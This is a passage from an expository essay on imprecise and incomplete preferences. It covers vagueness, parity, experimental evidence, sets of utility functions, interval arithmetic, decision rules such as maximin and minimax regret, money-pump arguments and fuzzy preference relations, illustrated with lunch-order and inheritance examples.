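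This rules out indifference but not ignorance. Suppose the letters are worth 50 to him and the piano is worth either 40 or 60, but he can't tell which. He might well say that he had no preference, and adding £10, worth one point, to the letters would not change his answer. But if he averaged the two values of the piano, treating them as equally likely, both options would be worth 50, and the £10 would make him prefer the letters, at 51. The argument therefore counts against the idea that people average over their own possible tastes, whether or not they have definite tastes.

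### Vagueness, parity and permissible attitudes

Philosophers who accept that some options have no ordinary ranking disagree about why. In Andersson and Herlitz's volume, John Broome argues that vagueness is the cause. "Bald" is vague because some people are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Broome assumes that a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, each with an exact boundary, and that a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. He writes about which option is better, but the account also applies to preference. On some sharpenings of what the man wants, the letters would rank first, and on others the piano would, so neither ranking is definitely true.

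Sharpenings resemble the hypotheses in a probability distribution, but a sharpening's probability would have to be the probability that it is the correct one, and on Broome's account none is uniquely correct. According to epistemicism, a rival theory of vagueness, every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. If that is right, there is always a truth about what the man prefers, and his sister can assign probabilities to what it might be, though she will never find out whether she was right.

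Broome once argued formally that unsettled comparisons could only be cases of vagueness. His argument used the principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample. A traveller wants to visit a large country and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France is not definitely not better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. But applying the principle to France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions.

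He relies more on a puzzle about sequences of choices. A student in occupied France can stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. On Monday he could leave by a fairly safe route, but he chooses to stay. On Tuesday only a more dangerous route is open, and he chooses to leave. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but he has taken the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one. On every sharpening, either leaving safely was better than staying, or staying was better than leaving dangerously. So the student definitely made a mistake, although neither choice was definitely the mistake.

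Ruth Chang, in the same volume, says he need not have made one. She thinks people may rationally change direction in life, even when they lose something by it. She also points out that anyone can settle whether a borderline man is bald by stipulating where baldness begins, but if someone torn between careers in banking and interior design stipulates that one is better, the question is still open. In her view, the two careers stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity.

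Her main argument that items on a par are comparable starts from a novelist and a poet, neither of whom is the better writer. If we keep making the novelist slightly worse, he eventually becomes terrible and clearly worse than the poet, so the two are then comparable. A slight change in one respect shouldn't make comparable writers incomparable, so the original novelist must be comparable with the poet too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this works like the ancient paradox in which removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap. If "comparable" is vague, she makes the same error, and if it is precise, she assumes her conclusion.

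If Chang is right, it is a fact that the two careers are on a par, and an adviser could be sure of it. Averaging over the adviser's distribution of utility functions would still misrepresent this fact, because none of the functions can represent parity. Each assigns a number to each career, and one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

Joshua Gert tried to explain such cases without a new basic relation, by giving each option a range of rationally permissible strengths of preference. *Value Relations* (Rabinowicz 2008) gives an example in which one option has the range 10 to 40 and another 5 to 30. One person may rationally favour the first with strength 30 and the second with strength 10, while another does the reverse, so reasonable people can disagree about which to prefer. On Gert's rule, one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the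 other's.

Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, showed that this rule cannot represent small improvements. Suppose the letters have the range 10 to 40 and the piano 5 to 30. For the letters with £10 to be better than the letters alone, their range has to start above 40. But then it is also entirely above the piano's range, so the £10 makes the letters better than the piano after all.

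Under a less strict rule, one option is better than another if neither end of its range is lower than the corresponding end of the other's and at least one is higher. Two options are then on a par only when one range lies strictly inside the other. Chang objects to this rule with an example of three fruit juices that are equally hard to rank. A mixture of any two might be better than either of them alone, but no better than the third. Under the rule, the three juices' ranges must be nested, so anything better than the juices with the widest and narrowest ranges must also be better than the juice with the middle range.

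Rabinowicz avoids these problems by replacing the ranges with complete rankings. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher, and the two are on a par if permissible rankings differ. All the rankings can put the letters with £10 above the letters alone, even if they differ on where to place the piano. This approach is similar to keeping a set of utility functions, one of the main alternatives to averaging.

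Neither Gert's account nor Rabinowicz's definition of parity implies that any individual's preferences are unsettled. Two people could have opposite preferences, both definite and both permissible. But Rabinowicz also allows for the kind of person the argument against probability depends on, someone who is not disposed to make a reasoned choice either way. She will choose if she has to, but the conflict between her reasons remains.

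### Experiments on imprecise preferences

The simplest experiment is to ask the same question more than once. Cailloux and Destercke cite Amos Tversky's 1969 report that people who choose repeatedly between the same two options often switch between them, even when nothing suggests that their tastes have changed. The switching could easily be noise around a definite preference.

Noise doesn't explain answers that shift in a predictable direction, as they did in the experiment on cleaning up a beach. Cailloux and Destercke also describe an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on preparing for an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. Two groups chose between the same two programmes, but one group read about lives saved and the other about deaths. The wording changed their preferences predictably.

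Cailloux and Destercke take such results as evidence that preferences are incomplete. They define a preference as an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in the context. By that definition, the experiments do show that some people have no preference between some options. But someone who has a definite preference and is misled by the wording would also fail the test, so an experiment that detects incompleteness in this sense can't distinguish it from error.

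Other experiments let people show their indecision deliberately. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) gave people lists of questions in which one option stayed the same and the other varied from row to row. In one list, for example, people chose between a sure amount of money and a lottery that paid $20 or nothing with equal chances. In each row, they could also let chance decide between the two options. Most did so in most of the questions, over ranges of values that Agranov and Ortoleva call "very large".

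This is the small-improvement argument applied to money. If someone is indifferent between the lottery and $7, she should prefer the lottery to $6 and $8 to the lottery, so she has no reason to randomise in either of those rows. Indifference can explain randomising in one row but not over a wide range. Slips of attention don't explain it either, because people randomise in row after row when they could simply choose. Nor does it help to suppose that she averages over her own possible tastes, because a random choice never has higher average utility than the better option.

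The result still does not show that her preference is unsettled. She might have a definite liking for randomising, which theories of choice other than expected utility can accommodate. Or she might have a definite taste but not know what it is, and randomise to hedge against choosing wrongly.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experimental design meant to tell indifference from incompleteness. Each person starts with some money and selects one or more items from each of several menus. At the end, the experimenters draw one menu at random. If she selected everything on it, she gets a random item and keeps all her money. If she selected only some items, she chooses again, and loses part of her money if her new choice was not among them. Someone who is indifferent therefore loses nothing by selecting everything. But Agranov and Ortoleva's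 subjects were willing to leave choices to chance over ranges too wide for indifference to explain, so selecting everything may not reliably indicate indifference.

Cailloux and Destercke mention another method, from Danan and Ziegelmeyer, who count two options as incomparable for a person if she would pay a small price to postpone choosing between them. Paying shows that the choice matters to her. It also suggests that she expects to know more later, which fits her not knowing her own preference at least as well as it fits her not having one.

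A better test would introduce the question in different ways and compare the answers people reach after thinking about it. If they reached the same answer regardless of the introduction, their earlier hesitation was probably ignorance. If careful people settled on different answers depending on the order in which they heard the considerations, as in Armstrong's simulations, it would be harder to argue that they had the answer all along. Even then, someone who believes in hidden preferences could say that some of the introductions were misleading.

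### Ought people to have precise preferences?

An economist could grant that people's preferences are unsettled but argue that this doesn't matter, because expected utility theory requires rational preferences to be complete and consistent. If so, perhaps an adviser should measure a client's welfare by the precise preferences she would have if she were rational. Many economists who study irrational behaviour take this approach, called preference purification, in which they attribute consistent preferences to people and treat departures from them as mistakes.

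Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that a person's interests can be imprecise even if expected utility theory is correct. The theory requires her to make her preferences precise, but the theory and her existing attitudes may not determine which precise preferences she should adopt. Until she has adopted some, there is no precise fact about which option serves her interests.

One of Thoma's examples is a puzzle about risk from the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between €250 million for certain and a gamble that pays €250 million on 89 tickets, €1.25 billion on ten and nothing on one. The second is between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion. People often take the certain sum in the first choice and the bigger prize in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory, because in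 each choice 89 of the tickets pay the same under both options, and without those tickets the two choices are identical.

She can become consistent by taking the gamble in the first choice, or by taking the smaller, likelier prize in the second, which would make her more averse to risk. Thoma suggests that often no psychological fact settles which change better reflects her attitude. A financial adviser who "corrected" her answers would then be choosing her attitude to risk for her. Averaging the two corrections has the same problem, because it also gives an exact figure that nothing in her attitudes supports.

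Thoma sees two practical dangers in false precision. Officials may intervene when nobody is acting against her own interests, for example to stop someone switching between two flats when neither suits her better and switching costs her nothing. They may also bring in their own values without noticing. Thoma suspects this happens when policy writers assume that shoppers who buy sugary snacks really want the healthier option.

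Thoma argues against the reply that each of us has an inner rational agent with precise preferences, which habit and emotion distort. If that were so, the economists would be measuring something real, but whenever a person's choices conflicted, at least one choice would have to go against her own better judgement. Thoma accepts that this sometimes happens, but clearly not always. She adds that people sometimes infer the inner agent from the rule that preferences ought to be consistent, which repeats the fallacy.

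A stronger reply, which Thoma attributes to Lukas Beck and Daniel Hausman, is that economists can use other reasons to choose among the ways of making a person's preferences precise. If her attitudes permit both a healthier and a less healthy version, choosing the healthier one doesn't go against anything she wants. This is a good defence of the policy, and Thoma largely accepts it, provided that officials are open about the policy and voters can control it. But using other reasons changes what the economists are measuring. An official who steers an undecided shopper towards fruit can say that this is good for her and consistent with her wishes, but not that she really wanted it.

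## Intervals and sets of utility functions

When a person's attitudes leave room for several precise versions of her preferences, an adviser can use a set-based method, which keeps every utility function compatible with the evidence and gives none of them a weight. For the man fetching lunch, the set is a list of candidates, one of which is right. The sister choosing between the letters and the piano can also use a set, but only the whole set describes her brother's preferences.

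A set of utility functions requires less information than a probability distribution over them, but it settles fewer choices. An adviser who averages over a distribution nearly always gets an answer, while one who uses a set often finds that cheese has higher utility under one function and ham under another, and then needs a further rule to choose between them.

### Arithmetic with intervals

The simplest set is an interval. Engineers use intervals when they know how large an error can be but not how likely each size of error is. Kreinovich, in *Probabilistic Interpretation of non-probabilistic approaches to uncertainty*, gives the example of factories that install cheap sensors and don't pay to calibrate them. If the manufacturer promises that a reading is never off by more than 2, a reading of 50 means that the true value lies somewhere in [48, 52]. The rules for adding and subtracting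 are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

The lowest possible difference between two quantities is the lowest value of the first minus the highest value of the second. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints.

Suppose the man knows nothing about his colleague's weight on flavour, w1, except that it lies between 0 and 1. Duck's utility, 10·w1, then lies in [0, 10], and fish's, 4 + 4·w1, lies in [4, 8]. The difference, duck minus fish, is 6·w1 − 4, which lies in [−4, 2]. The subtraction rule gives a wider interval, [−8, 6], which includes impossible values. Duck can't be 8 points worse than fish, because duck scores 0 only if she cares about nothing but price, and fish scores 8 only if she cares about nothing but flavour.

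The rule went wrong because it lets the two utilities vary separately, when the same weight fixes both. This is called the dependency problem. The same rule even puts the utility of duck minus itself in [−10, 10], although the difference must be 0.

Kreinovich notes that evaluating a formula one operation at a time always gives an interval that contains the true range but is often too wide. One remedy is to split the range of w1 into pieces, do the subtraction on each piece and combine the results. Two equal pieces give [−6, 4] and four give [−5, 3], approaching the true range of [−4, 2]. Another remedy is to check whether the result only rises or only falls as w1 increases. Since 6·w1 − 4 always rises with w1, its minimum and maximum are at the ends of w1's range.

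### Keeping whole functions

It is simpler to keep the dependence from the start. Suppose the colleague says that she prefers fish to duck, which means w1 is at most 2/3. Duck's utility now lies in [0, 6.67] and fish's in [4, 6.67]. These intervals overlap, so recording only them loses the preference she stated. Keeping the utility functions preserves it, because fish's utility, 4 + 4·w1, is at least as high as duck's, 10·w1, for every w1 up to 2/3.

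He can also infer preferences she didn't state. Ham scores 7 whatever her weights are, and neither duck nor fish can now score more than 6.67, so ham beats both. Cheese scores 9 − 4·w1, which is above 7 only when w1 is below 0.5, so he still can't rank cheese against ham. He has two sandwiches left to consider instead of four.

Cailloux and Destercke call a preference "necessary" when it holds under every model compatible with what the person has said. The models don't have to be weighted sums. In one of their examples, an analyst knows only that someone prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), where the numbers are scores on three criteria, and that when any two options have the same score on a criterion, that score doesn't affect how she compares them. The analyst can conclude that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but can't say how she would compare (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2).

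Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that sets of this kind are what expected utility theory becomes without completeness. They kept transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. A person's preferences among lotteries satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any two lotteries p and q,

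p is at least as good as q if and only if EU(p, u) ≥ EU(q, u) for every u in U.

The theorem covers any finite list of prizes, and also amounts of money between two fixed limits. If U contains just one function, the theorem reduces to the ordinary one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had foreseen something like this generalization. A 2002 draft of the paper, signed Manolo, quotes their remark that a theory without completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they left for another time.

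More than one set can represent the same preferences. The preferences stay the same if one multiplies a function in the set by a positive number, adds a constant to it, or expands the set to include the sum of two of its functions. Dubra and colleagues proved that any two sets representing the same preferences differ only by such steps and their limits.

The draft also explains that averaging the utility functions in a set preserves every necessary preference, meaning one that holds for every function in the set, provided that each function gets some positive weight. But averaging also adds rankings that the evidence didn't supply, such as cheese over ham. Nobody can tell from the average alone which rankings came from the evidence and which came from the weights.

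Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, consider the rival idea of giving each lottery an interval of utility, and show that it requires extra axioms. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, discusses an axiom that they studied: if someone can't rank A against B and can't rank C against D, then she can't rank an even chance of A or C against an even chance of B or D. A coin toss between cheese and duck, with a free biscuit either way, is plainly better than the same toss without the biscuit. But the colleague might be unable to rank cheese with a biscuit against duck alone, or duck with a biscuit against cheese alone. If she can't rank either pair, the axiom leaves the two tosses unranked. A set of utility functions ranks the toss with the biscuit higher, because the biscuit adds utility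 under every function in the set.

A person's beliefs can be as unsettled as her preferences. For this case, Nau derives a set of pairs in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function.

### Choosing among what remains

The most cautious rule, unanimity, discards an option only if some other option is at least as good under every function in the set and better under at least one. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which keeps an option only if it is best under at least one function. Both rules can leave more than one option.

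Two other rules, maximin and minimax regret, nearly always do. Maximin picks the option whose lowest possible utility is highest. An option's regret under a given utility function is the gap between its utility and that of the best available option, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes this as choosing first and then letting an adversary pick the utility function. The figures below are for the case where the man knows nothing about w1, and Adam and Destercke calculated the regrets.

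| Sandwich | Lowest utility | Largest regret | When the regret is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 5 | Only flavour matters, and duck scores 10 |
| Duck | 0 | 9 | Only price matters, and cheese scores 9 |
| Fish | 4 | 5 | Only price matters, and cheese scores 9 |
| Ham | 7 | 3 | Only flavour matters, and duck scores 10 |

Maximin and minimax regret both select ham. Unanimity rules out nothing, because each sandwich beats each of the others under some weight. Levi's rule drops fish, because it isn't the best sandwich under any weight.

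Suppose the man draws lots, with a 40% chance of buying duck and a 60% chance of buying ham. The expected utility is 0.4 × 10·w1 + 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 + 4·w1, which is 0.2 more than fish whatever her weights are. So unanimity ranks the draw above fish, though it ranks neither duck nor ham above fish. Lederman thinks this is a mistake, since the man will come back with a sandwich, not a lottery. He proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, by which nobody should prefer one lottery to another unless she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. He proves that this axiom conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a wide enough range of outcomes, and he develops a theory that gives up independence.

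How much this should worry an adviser depends on what the set represents. If the colleague has a definite weight, at least one of duck and ham is better than fish for her. Ham is better if the weight is below 3/4, and duck if it is above 2/3. The man doesn't know which, and preferring the draw is no stranger than preferring any other good gamble. If she has no definite weight, nothing about her makes either sandwich better than fish, and Lederman's complaint is much harder to answer.

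Maximin and minimax regret can select different options. When the colleague has said that flavour matters somewhat more to her, so that w1 lies between 0.5 and 1, maximin still selects ham, which guarantees 7. But ham's largest regret is still 3, while duck and fish now tie at 2. Minimax regret is less pessimistic because it takes into account the 10 that she would have got from duck if she cared only about flavour, which maximin ignores. It is also harder to compute. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), which develops both rules for programs that choose what to ask a user, notes that a theorem that simplifies the maximin problem for a continuous range of options doesn't apply to regret.

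Stranger still, regret depends on what else is for sale. Suppose the man is not certain he heard his colleague correctly and widens the range to [0.4, 1]. Fish now has the smallest maximum regret, at 2. At the shop he finds that duck, which he wasn't going to buy, has sold out. Without duck, the maximum regret falls to 1 for ham and 1.8 for fish, so he buys ham instead.

For the same reason, small regret on the current set of options does not guarantee small regret on a later set. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* uses this point to explain its approach. The policies available to a transplant service change over time, so the method tries to learn each person's weights accurately enough to reuse them, rather than to find one policy that nobody would much regret.

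### What a change of scale does

The units of a utility function are arbitrary, which is a serious problem for averaging but not for unanimity. Multiplying a utility function by ten or adding a constant to it doesn't change whether ham scores higher than duck. Levi's rule also avoids the problem, because rescaling a function doesn't change which option scores highest.

The rules that give a definite answer have no such protection. In the example of the two workmates, one thinks the colleague's weights are 0.9 for flavour and 0.1 for cheapness, and the other thinks they are the reverse. The man can scale each function so that its weights sum to 1 or so that its weight on cheapness is 1.

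| Sandwich | Largest regret, weights sum to 1 | Largest regret, cheapness weight is 1 | Lowest utility, weights sum to 1 | Lowest utility, cheapness weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 3.6 | 36 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Duck | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Fish | 4.2 | 14 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Ham | 2 | 20 | 7 | 7.8 |

Minimax regret and maximin both select ham on the first scale, but on the second, minimax regret selects duck and maximin selects cheese. Maximin also depends on the zero point. If, on the first scale, the man adds 10 to every utility under the second workmate's hypothesis, each option's lowest utility comes from the other hypothesis and maximin selects duck. The regrets don't change, because the 10 cancels out of every difference.

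Maximin and minimax regret therefore need a common scale, as averaging does. Without one, an adviser can use only unanimity, which here rules out none of the four sandwiches, or Levi's rule, which rules out all but cheese and duck.

### Arbitrary ends and extreme cases

Intervals were used partly to avoid inventing numbers, but someone still has to choose the two endpoints, and the choice can matter a great deal. If the colleague's weight could be anything from 0.2 to 1, minimax regret selects ham. If the range starts at 0.4 it selects fish, and if it starts at 0.6 it selects duck. The man can't tell from "somewhat more" where the range should start. Unanimity is less sensitive to the exact endpoints, since moving one slightly usually leaves the same options in play, but near a crossing point even a small move can change which options remain.

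Loui, Feldman and Kyburg (2013), in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, propose that the adviser keep a series of intervals instead of settling on one, starting with wide ones that are almost certainly right and moving to narrower ones that are more likely to be wrong. For each decision he uses the safest interval that is narrow enough to decide it, and he makes no decision if that interval is too likely to be wrong. Their example is someone who finds a berry. Eating it is worth 10 if it is good and −30 if it is bad. Leaving it is worth 0, or −10 if she gets hungry later. All four berries she has eaten so far were good, and she went hungry on three of 14 earlier trips. With intervals at 99% confidence, eating the berry is worth between about −16 and 10 and leaving it between −5.5 and 0, so she can't decide. At 75% confidence the ranges are 0 to 10 and −3 to −1.5, so she should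 eat it.

This works when the evidence has a known error rate, as a sample of berries does. The man has only one remark, and he doesn't know its error rate. He could narrow his range to [0.5, 0.7] and buy ham, or to [0.7, 1] and buy duck, but he can't tell which is more likely to mislead him.

The ends of the range matter so much because maximin and minimax regret depend only on worst cases. Ham's largest regret, 3, occurs when the colleague doesn't care about price. The man may think that very unlikely, but unless he excludes that extreme from the set, it influences his choice as much as any other utility function in it.

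Kreinovich shows how far worst cases can be from likely ones. The sum of 100 measurement errors, none larger than 1, could be as large as 100. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, the sum has a standard deviation of only about 5.8, so a total near 100 is practically impossible. He still recommends the wide, guaranteed interval for work such as nuclear engineering, because errors are not always independent and the total can reach 100 if they all fall in the same direction. Answers about preferences can also shift in the same direction, as they did when people read about an epidemic in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. But a rule that guards against every possibility is a poor guide when little is at stake, as in choosing lunch.

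The opposite complaint about unanimity is that it decides too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports a similar objection from the philosopher Jon Williamson, who holds that a theory that leaves bets incomparable leads to paralysis. The encyclopedia replies that the incomparability is "not a bug, it's a feature", because the theory exists to represent it. That reply is partly right. If the man can't rank ham against duck, he has a reason to ring his colleague. He can also use a criterion other than her utility, such as which sandwich will keep until three o'clock. But he does have to come back with something, and the theory provides no rule for choosing it.

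### Refusing a sure gain

The best-known objection concerns choices made one after another. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, aims it at people who use intervals for their beliefs. He describes two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, which someone hears about in advance and then receives in quick succession:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

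Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. Now suppose she will say only that the probability of rain lies between 10% and 80%. Bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. Her interval extends to both sides of each threshold, so she may accept or refuse either bet. She can therefore refuse both and pass up a guaranteed $5 without breaking any rule. Someone with a single probability would always take at least one, because every probability is below 60% or above 40%.

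Incomplete preferences can also lead someone to make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Lederman describes a shopper who has no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges. She is offered four apples for two of her oranges, then four oranges for two of her apples, and has no preference about whether to accept either trade. If she declines both, she has passed up a net gain of two apples and two oranges, which she would certainly have liked. The student in occupied France, who stayed on Monday and left by the dangerous route on Tuesday, suffered the same kind of loss.

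Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem and rejects them all. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of her interval, 45%. But then she should pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and Elga questions how evidence too thin to support an exact probability could support an exact price. The same objection applies to minimax regret, which always gives the same answer as the midpoint for a single bet. The agent could instead narrow her interval when she acts, so that refusing bet A commits her to thinking rain at least 60% likely, but refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather.

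The remaining proposal is that she should plan ahead, or judge the two choices as a sequence, so that having refused A she must accept B. Elga replies by imagining that she is offered B without ever having been offered A. She cares only about money, and accepting or refusing B has the same consequences in both situations, so he argues that accepting B can't be optional in one and required in the other.

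The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies to Elga's argument. Chandler and, separately, Sahlin and Weirich pointed out that one kind of rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that this kind of rule has odd consequences in other cases, and that a rule can legitimately permit refusing both bets. They add that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are incommensurable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets.

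A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what she could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses one to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Suppose the man in his late mother's flat has already chosen the letters with £10. Someone offers him the piano in exchange, and he has no preference, so he may accept. He may then swap the piano for the letters alone, since he has no preference between those either. He now has the letters without the £10. He prefers what he had at first, and he knew from the start what the offers would be. Gustafsson doesn't think it matters that such offers are unlikely, because in his view whether someone is rational can't depend on the situations she happens to meet.

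*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay for AI safety researchers, points out that the man's preferences don't force him to make both swaps. He can follow a policy of never choosing anything he likes less than an option he has already turned down. Once he has swapped the letters and £10 for the piano, the policy rules out swapping the piano for the letters alone.

The essay also argues that this policy never makes him act against a preference, provided that his strict preferences are transitive and that he knows what is coming and looks ahead. Suppose it did after he turned down A, by forbidding B, because he likes B less than A, and requiring C, although he likes C less than B. By transitivity, he also likes C less than A. Every option at the second stage was therefore worse than A, so he would have kept A if he had looked ahead.

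The same policy handles Elga's bets. A person who refuses bet A turns down the chance to take both bets and gain $5. Refusing bet B too would leave her with nothing, which the policy rules out, so she takes bet B.

Elga's question about the two situations also applies to this policy, and it is hard to answer for someone acting on her own behalf. An adviser can answer it more easily, because his client will judge him on what she has after the whole series of choices. If he traded away her £10, he could hardly defend himself by saying that each swap was permissible. He must, however, remember what he has turned down for her, which someone who averages with fixed weights doesn't need to do.

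## Fuzzy sets and possibility theory

The man fetching lunch could not say whether his range of weights should start at 0.4 or at 0.5, and his order depended on it. With an interval, he has to choose, because each weight is either in it or out of it. In a fuzzy set, weights can belong to a greater or lesser degree, so membership can fall gradually towards the edges. But he then has to supply a degree for every weight and know what the degrees mean.

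### Membership functions

The engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets for classes that have no exact criteria of membership. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks clearly aren't, but Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, considered starfish and bacteria doubtful cases. A fuzzy set has a membership function, which gives every object a membership degree from 0 to 1. An ordinary set is the special case in which every degree is either 0 or 1. For the fuzzy set of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested a degree of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He admitted that these figures were subjective, but insisted that a fuzzy set is "completely nonstatistical in nature". The 0.2 is the degree to which 10 belongs to the set, and doesn't reflect any doubt about how large 10 is.

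According to Kreinovich, Zadeh wanted to use advice that experts could give only in words. Control systems that were optimal in theory often did worse than human operators. A skilled driver could explain that if the car in front is close and slows down a little, one should brake slightly. But when engineers asked how hard to brake, most experts had no answer, and the rest gave a different figure each time.

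Suppose the colleague finally answers her phone and says that flavour is about half of what she cares about. The man could represent "w1 is about a half" with a triangle:

μ(w1) = (w1 − 0.2)/0.3 for w1 from 0.2 to 0.5

μ(w1) = (0.8 − w1)/0.3 for w1 from 0.5 to 0.8

and 0 everywhere else. A weight of 0.5 then has a degree of 1, a weight of 0.65 has a degree of 0.5, and a weight of 0.7 has a degree of 1/3.

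### What a degree can mean

Dubois and Prade (1997), in *The three semantics of fuzzy sets*, separate three meanings of a membership degree: similarity, preference and uncertainty. For example, a host who gives two spoons of sugar a degree of 0.7 may mean that tea with two spoons is fairly close to a typical sweet tea (similarity), or that her guest would be fairly happy with it (preference). Or she may have heard that he takes his tea sweet, and mean that two spoons is a fairly plausible guess at what he takes (uncertainty).

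When the guest says "two, please", the plausibility of two spoons rises to 1, but the tea is no closer to a typical sweet tea than before. *Making sense of fuzzy sets* makes a similar distinction between fuzzy sets that describe something graded and fuzzy sets that describe incomplete knowledge of something precise. The distinction also affects the logic. According to *Gradualness, uncertainty and bipolarity*, the degree of truth of a compound statement can be calculated from the degrees of truth of its parts alone, but a degree of belief can't be calculated this way.

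Much of the dispute over probability comes from confusing these meanings. Suppose the host assigns degrees of 0.7, 0.9 and 1 to two, three and four spoons. A critic who reads these as the probabilities that the guest wants each amount will object that they add up to 2.6 rather than 1. But they don't have to add up to 1 if the host was describing how sweet each cup is. Enthusiasts for fuzzy sets make the opposite mistake when they complain that probability can't describe sweetness. Probability is meant to describe uncertainty, and a host who has counted the spoons isn't uncertain about how sweet the cup is.

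Kreinovich blames misunderstandings on both sides, including the belief that Zadeh wanted to replace probability. When Ronald Yager asked Zadeh about possibility and probability in a 2011 interview for the magazine *Mathware*, Zadeh answered, "You need both." His example was being told that the probability that X is large is small, which combines a probability with a vague word. But possibility theory and probability theory do compete when degrees stand for plausibility, because both then represent ignorance.

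An adviser who confuses the meanings can also act badly. Suppose the host's notes give four spoons a degree of 0.3. If 0.3 means the guest would barely enjoy such a cup, she shouldn't serve it. If it means she doubts he takes four, he might still love it, and she should ask. Degrees of preference, like utilities, also need a common scale before she can compare them across hypotheses about her guest.

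### Fuzzy preference relations

Membership degrees can be assigned to pairs of options as well as to single options. Zadeh defined a fuzzy relation as a fuzzy set of ordered pairs. In his example, "much greater than" holds to degree 1 between 100 and 1, to degree 0.7 between 100 and 10, and to degree 0 between 10 and 5. In a fuzzy preference relation, the degree for a pair measures the extent to which a person considers the first option at least as good as the second.

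This seems to suit the man in his late mother's flat. His sister could record that, to degree 0.6, he finds the letters at least as good as the piano, and that, to the same degree, he finds the piano at least as good as the letters. She wouldn't have to invent a utility function for the hypothesis that he has no settled preference. She could also record that he definitely prefers the letters with £10 to the letters alone, but that the £10 barely affects how the letters compare with the piano.

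She still needs a rule for choosing. Suppose there is also a clock, and she fills in a table after watching him for longer. Each number in the table is the degree to which he finds the item on the left at least as good as the item at the top.

| | Letters | Piano | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Piano | 0.5 | | 0.9 |
| Clock | 0.7 | 0.3 | |

Sergei Orlovsky proposed a rule for such tables in 1978. It first subtracts the smaller degree in each pair from the larger. The man prefers the letters over the piano to degree 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, the piano over the clock to degree 0.6, and the clock over the letters to degree 0.3. The sister then finds the strongest preference against each item, which is 0.3 for the letters, 0.2 for the piano and 0.6 for the clock. She chooses the piano because it has the lowest of these values.

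The rule gives an answer even though these preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can represent. Many theorists would reject the table as inconsistent. The usual fuzzy version of transitivity requires the degree of preference for the letters over the clock to be at least 0.7, the smaller of the degrees for the letters over the piano and the piano over the clock.

The rule is also sensitive to small differences. If the sister had written 0.9 instead of 0.7 for the letters over the piano, she would have chosen the letters. If only two items are on offer and they are tied, raising one degree by 0.01 determines the choice. The relation can represent the man's indecision about the £10, but under the rule the £10 still determines the choice, as it does under averaging. The sister would also have to say whether 0.7 measures how strongly he leans towards the letters or how sure she is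 that he does.

### Fuzzy numbers and level cuts

With the triangle for w1, the utility of each sandwich becomes a fuzzy number, a fuzzy set of numbers whose degrees rise to a single peak and then fall. The level cut at α is the set of values whose degree is at least α. For w1, it runs from 0.2 + 0.3α to 0.8 − 0.3α. The man calculates the range of each utility over each cut, which treats a fuzzy number as a stack of intervals with the widest at the bottom.

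| Sandwich | Lowest, peak and highest utility | Cut at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5.8, 7, 8.2 | 6.4 to 7.6 |
| Duck | 2, 5, 8 | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| Fish | 4.8, 6, 7.2 | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Ham | 7, 7, 7 | 7 |

Cheese and ham have the same peak, and their ranges overlap, so the table doesn't settle which to buy. Aliev, Huseynov and Kreinovich, in *Decision Making under Interval and Fuzzy Uncertainty*, reduce each fuzzy utility to one number. For a single interval they use a rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz,

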